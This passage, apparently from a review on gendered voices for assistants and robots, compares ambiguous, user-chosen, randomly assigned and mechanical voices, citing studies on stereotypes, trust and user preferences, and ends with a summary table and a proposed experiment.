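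Letting users choose a voice does not make them assign less gender to the assistant, because most available voices sound clearly male or female, but it does stop the company from deciding that assistants should be women. It might also reduce how often men give orders to a female voice, since men in Danielescu and colleagues' survey strongly favoured the masculine one. Users' choices could still follow stereotypes, and they may vary by country. In an earlier study by De Cet, Swedish participants disliked female voices for cleaning robots because of the stereotype, while Italian participants found female voices kinder and more pleasant for assistance.

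Using several voices would address UNESCO's concern more directly. If people hear men and women take orders equally often, they have less reason to connect service with women. This works only if the company does not give each job the voice people prefer for it. Research that Mahmood and Huang cite found that people often favoured masculine voices for information and feminine ones for social interaction. They also trusted feminine voices more in home automation and masculine ones more in an office. A company that followed these preferences would reproduce the stereotypes even though it used several voices.

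Random assignment would avoid that problem, but an assistant that kept changing its voice would be harder to get used to. This matters because *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* attributes negative reactions to ambiguous voices mainly to unfamiliarity. Giving each user one random voice, as Google has done in some languages, would let them get used to it while still balancing voices across the population. However, each user would still hear only one gender from the assistant, so their own associations might not change.

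In a survey by Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser, which Mahmood and Huang cite, 32.4% of people preferred a robotic voice for a conversational assistant, compared with 20.6% for a feminine voice and 11.8% for a masculine one. But these were stated preferences, and listeners in experiments usually like synthetic voices better when they sound more human.

Mechanical voices may also make gender matter less. De Cet describes an experiment by Eyssel and colleagues in which people felt closer to a robot of their own gender, particularly when it had a human-like voice. A mechanical voice may also make listeners more cautious. Becker and colleagues, whom De Cet also cites, found that people complied more with a natural-sounding robot even when its advice was wrong. The drawback is the masculine default, since people may imagine a machine-like voice as male.

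| Approach | What it could change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous voice | People assign less gender to the machine | Often heard as male, and liked slightly less |
| User choice without a preset | The company no longer casts assistants as women | Users still hear a gender and may choose by stereotype |
| Several voices, assigned at random | Service is no longer linked mainly with women | Little effect on someone who always hears the same voice |
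| Openly mechanical voice | Gender may matter less, and users may be more cautious | People may find it unpleasant or assume it is male |

No experiment appears to have compared all four approaches. To separate the effect of ambiguity from that of a mechanical sound, researchers could make male, female and ambiguous voices in both natural and robotic versions, then ask people to draw the speaker. If people also drew gender-neutral speakers for the robotic male and female voices, Sam's mechanical sound would explain much of its apparent success.

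The best choice also depends on who uses the machine. On a personal phone, a menu with no preset voice has few drawbacks and can include an ambiguous voice for anyone who wants one. A museum guide or a delivery robot speaks to many people who cannot each choose its voice. Most of the evidence that ambiguous voices lead people to gender machines less comes from robots in public roles like these, so the case for using such a voice is strongest there.
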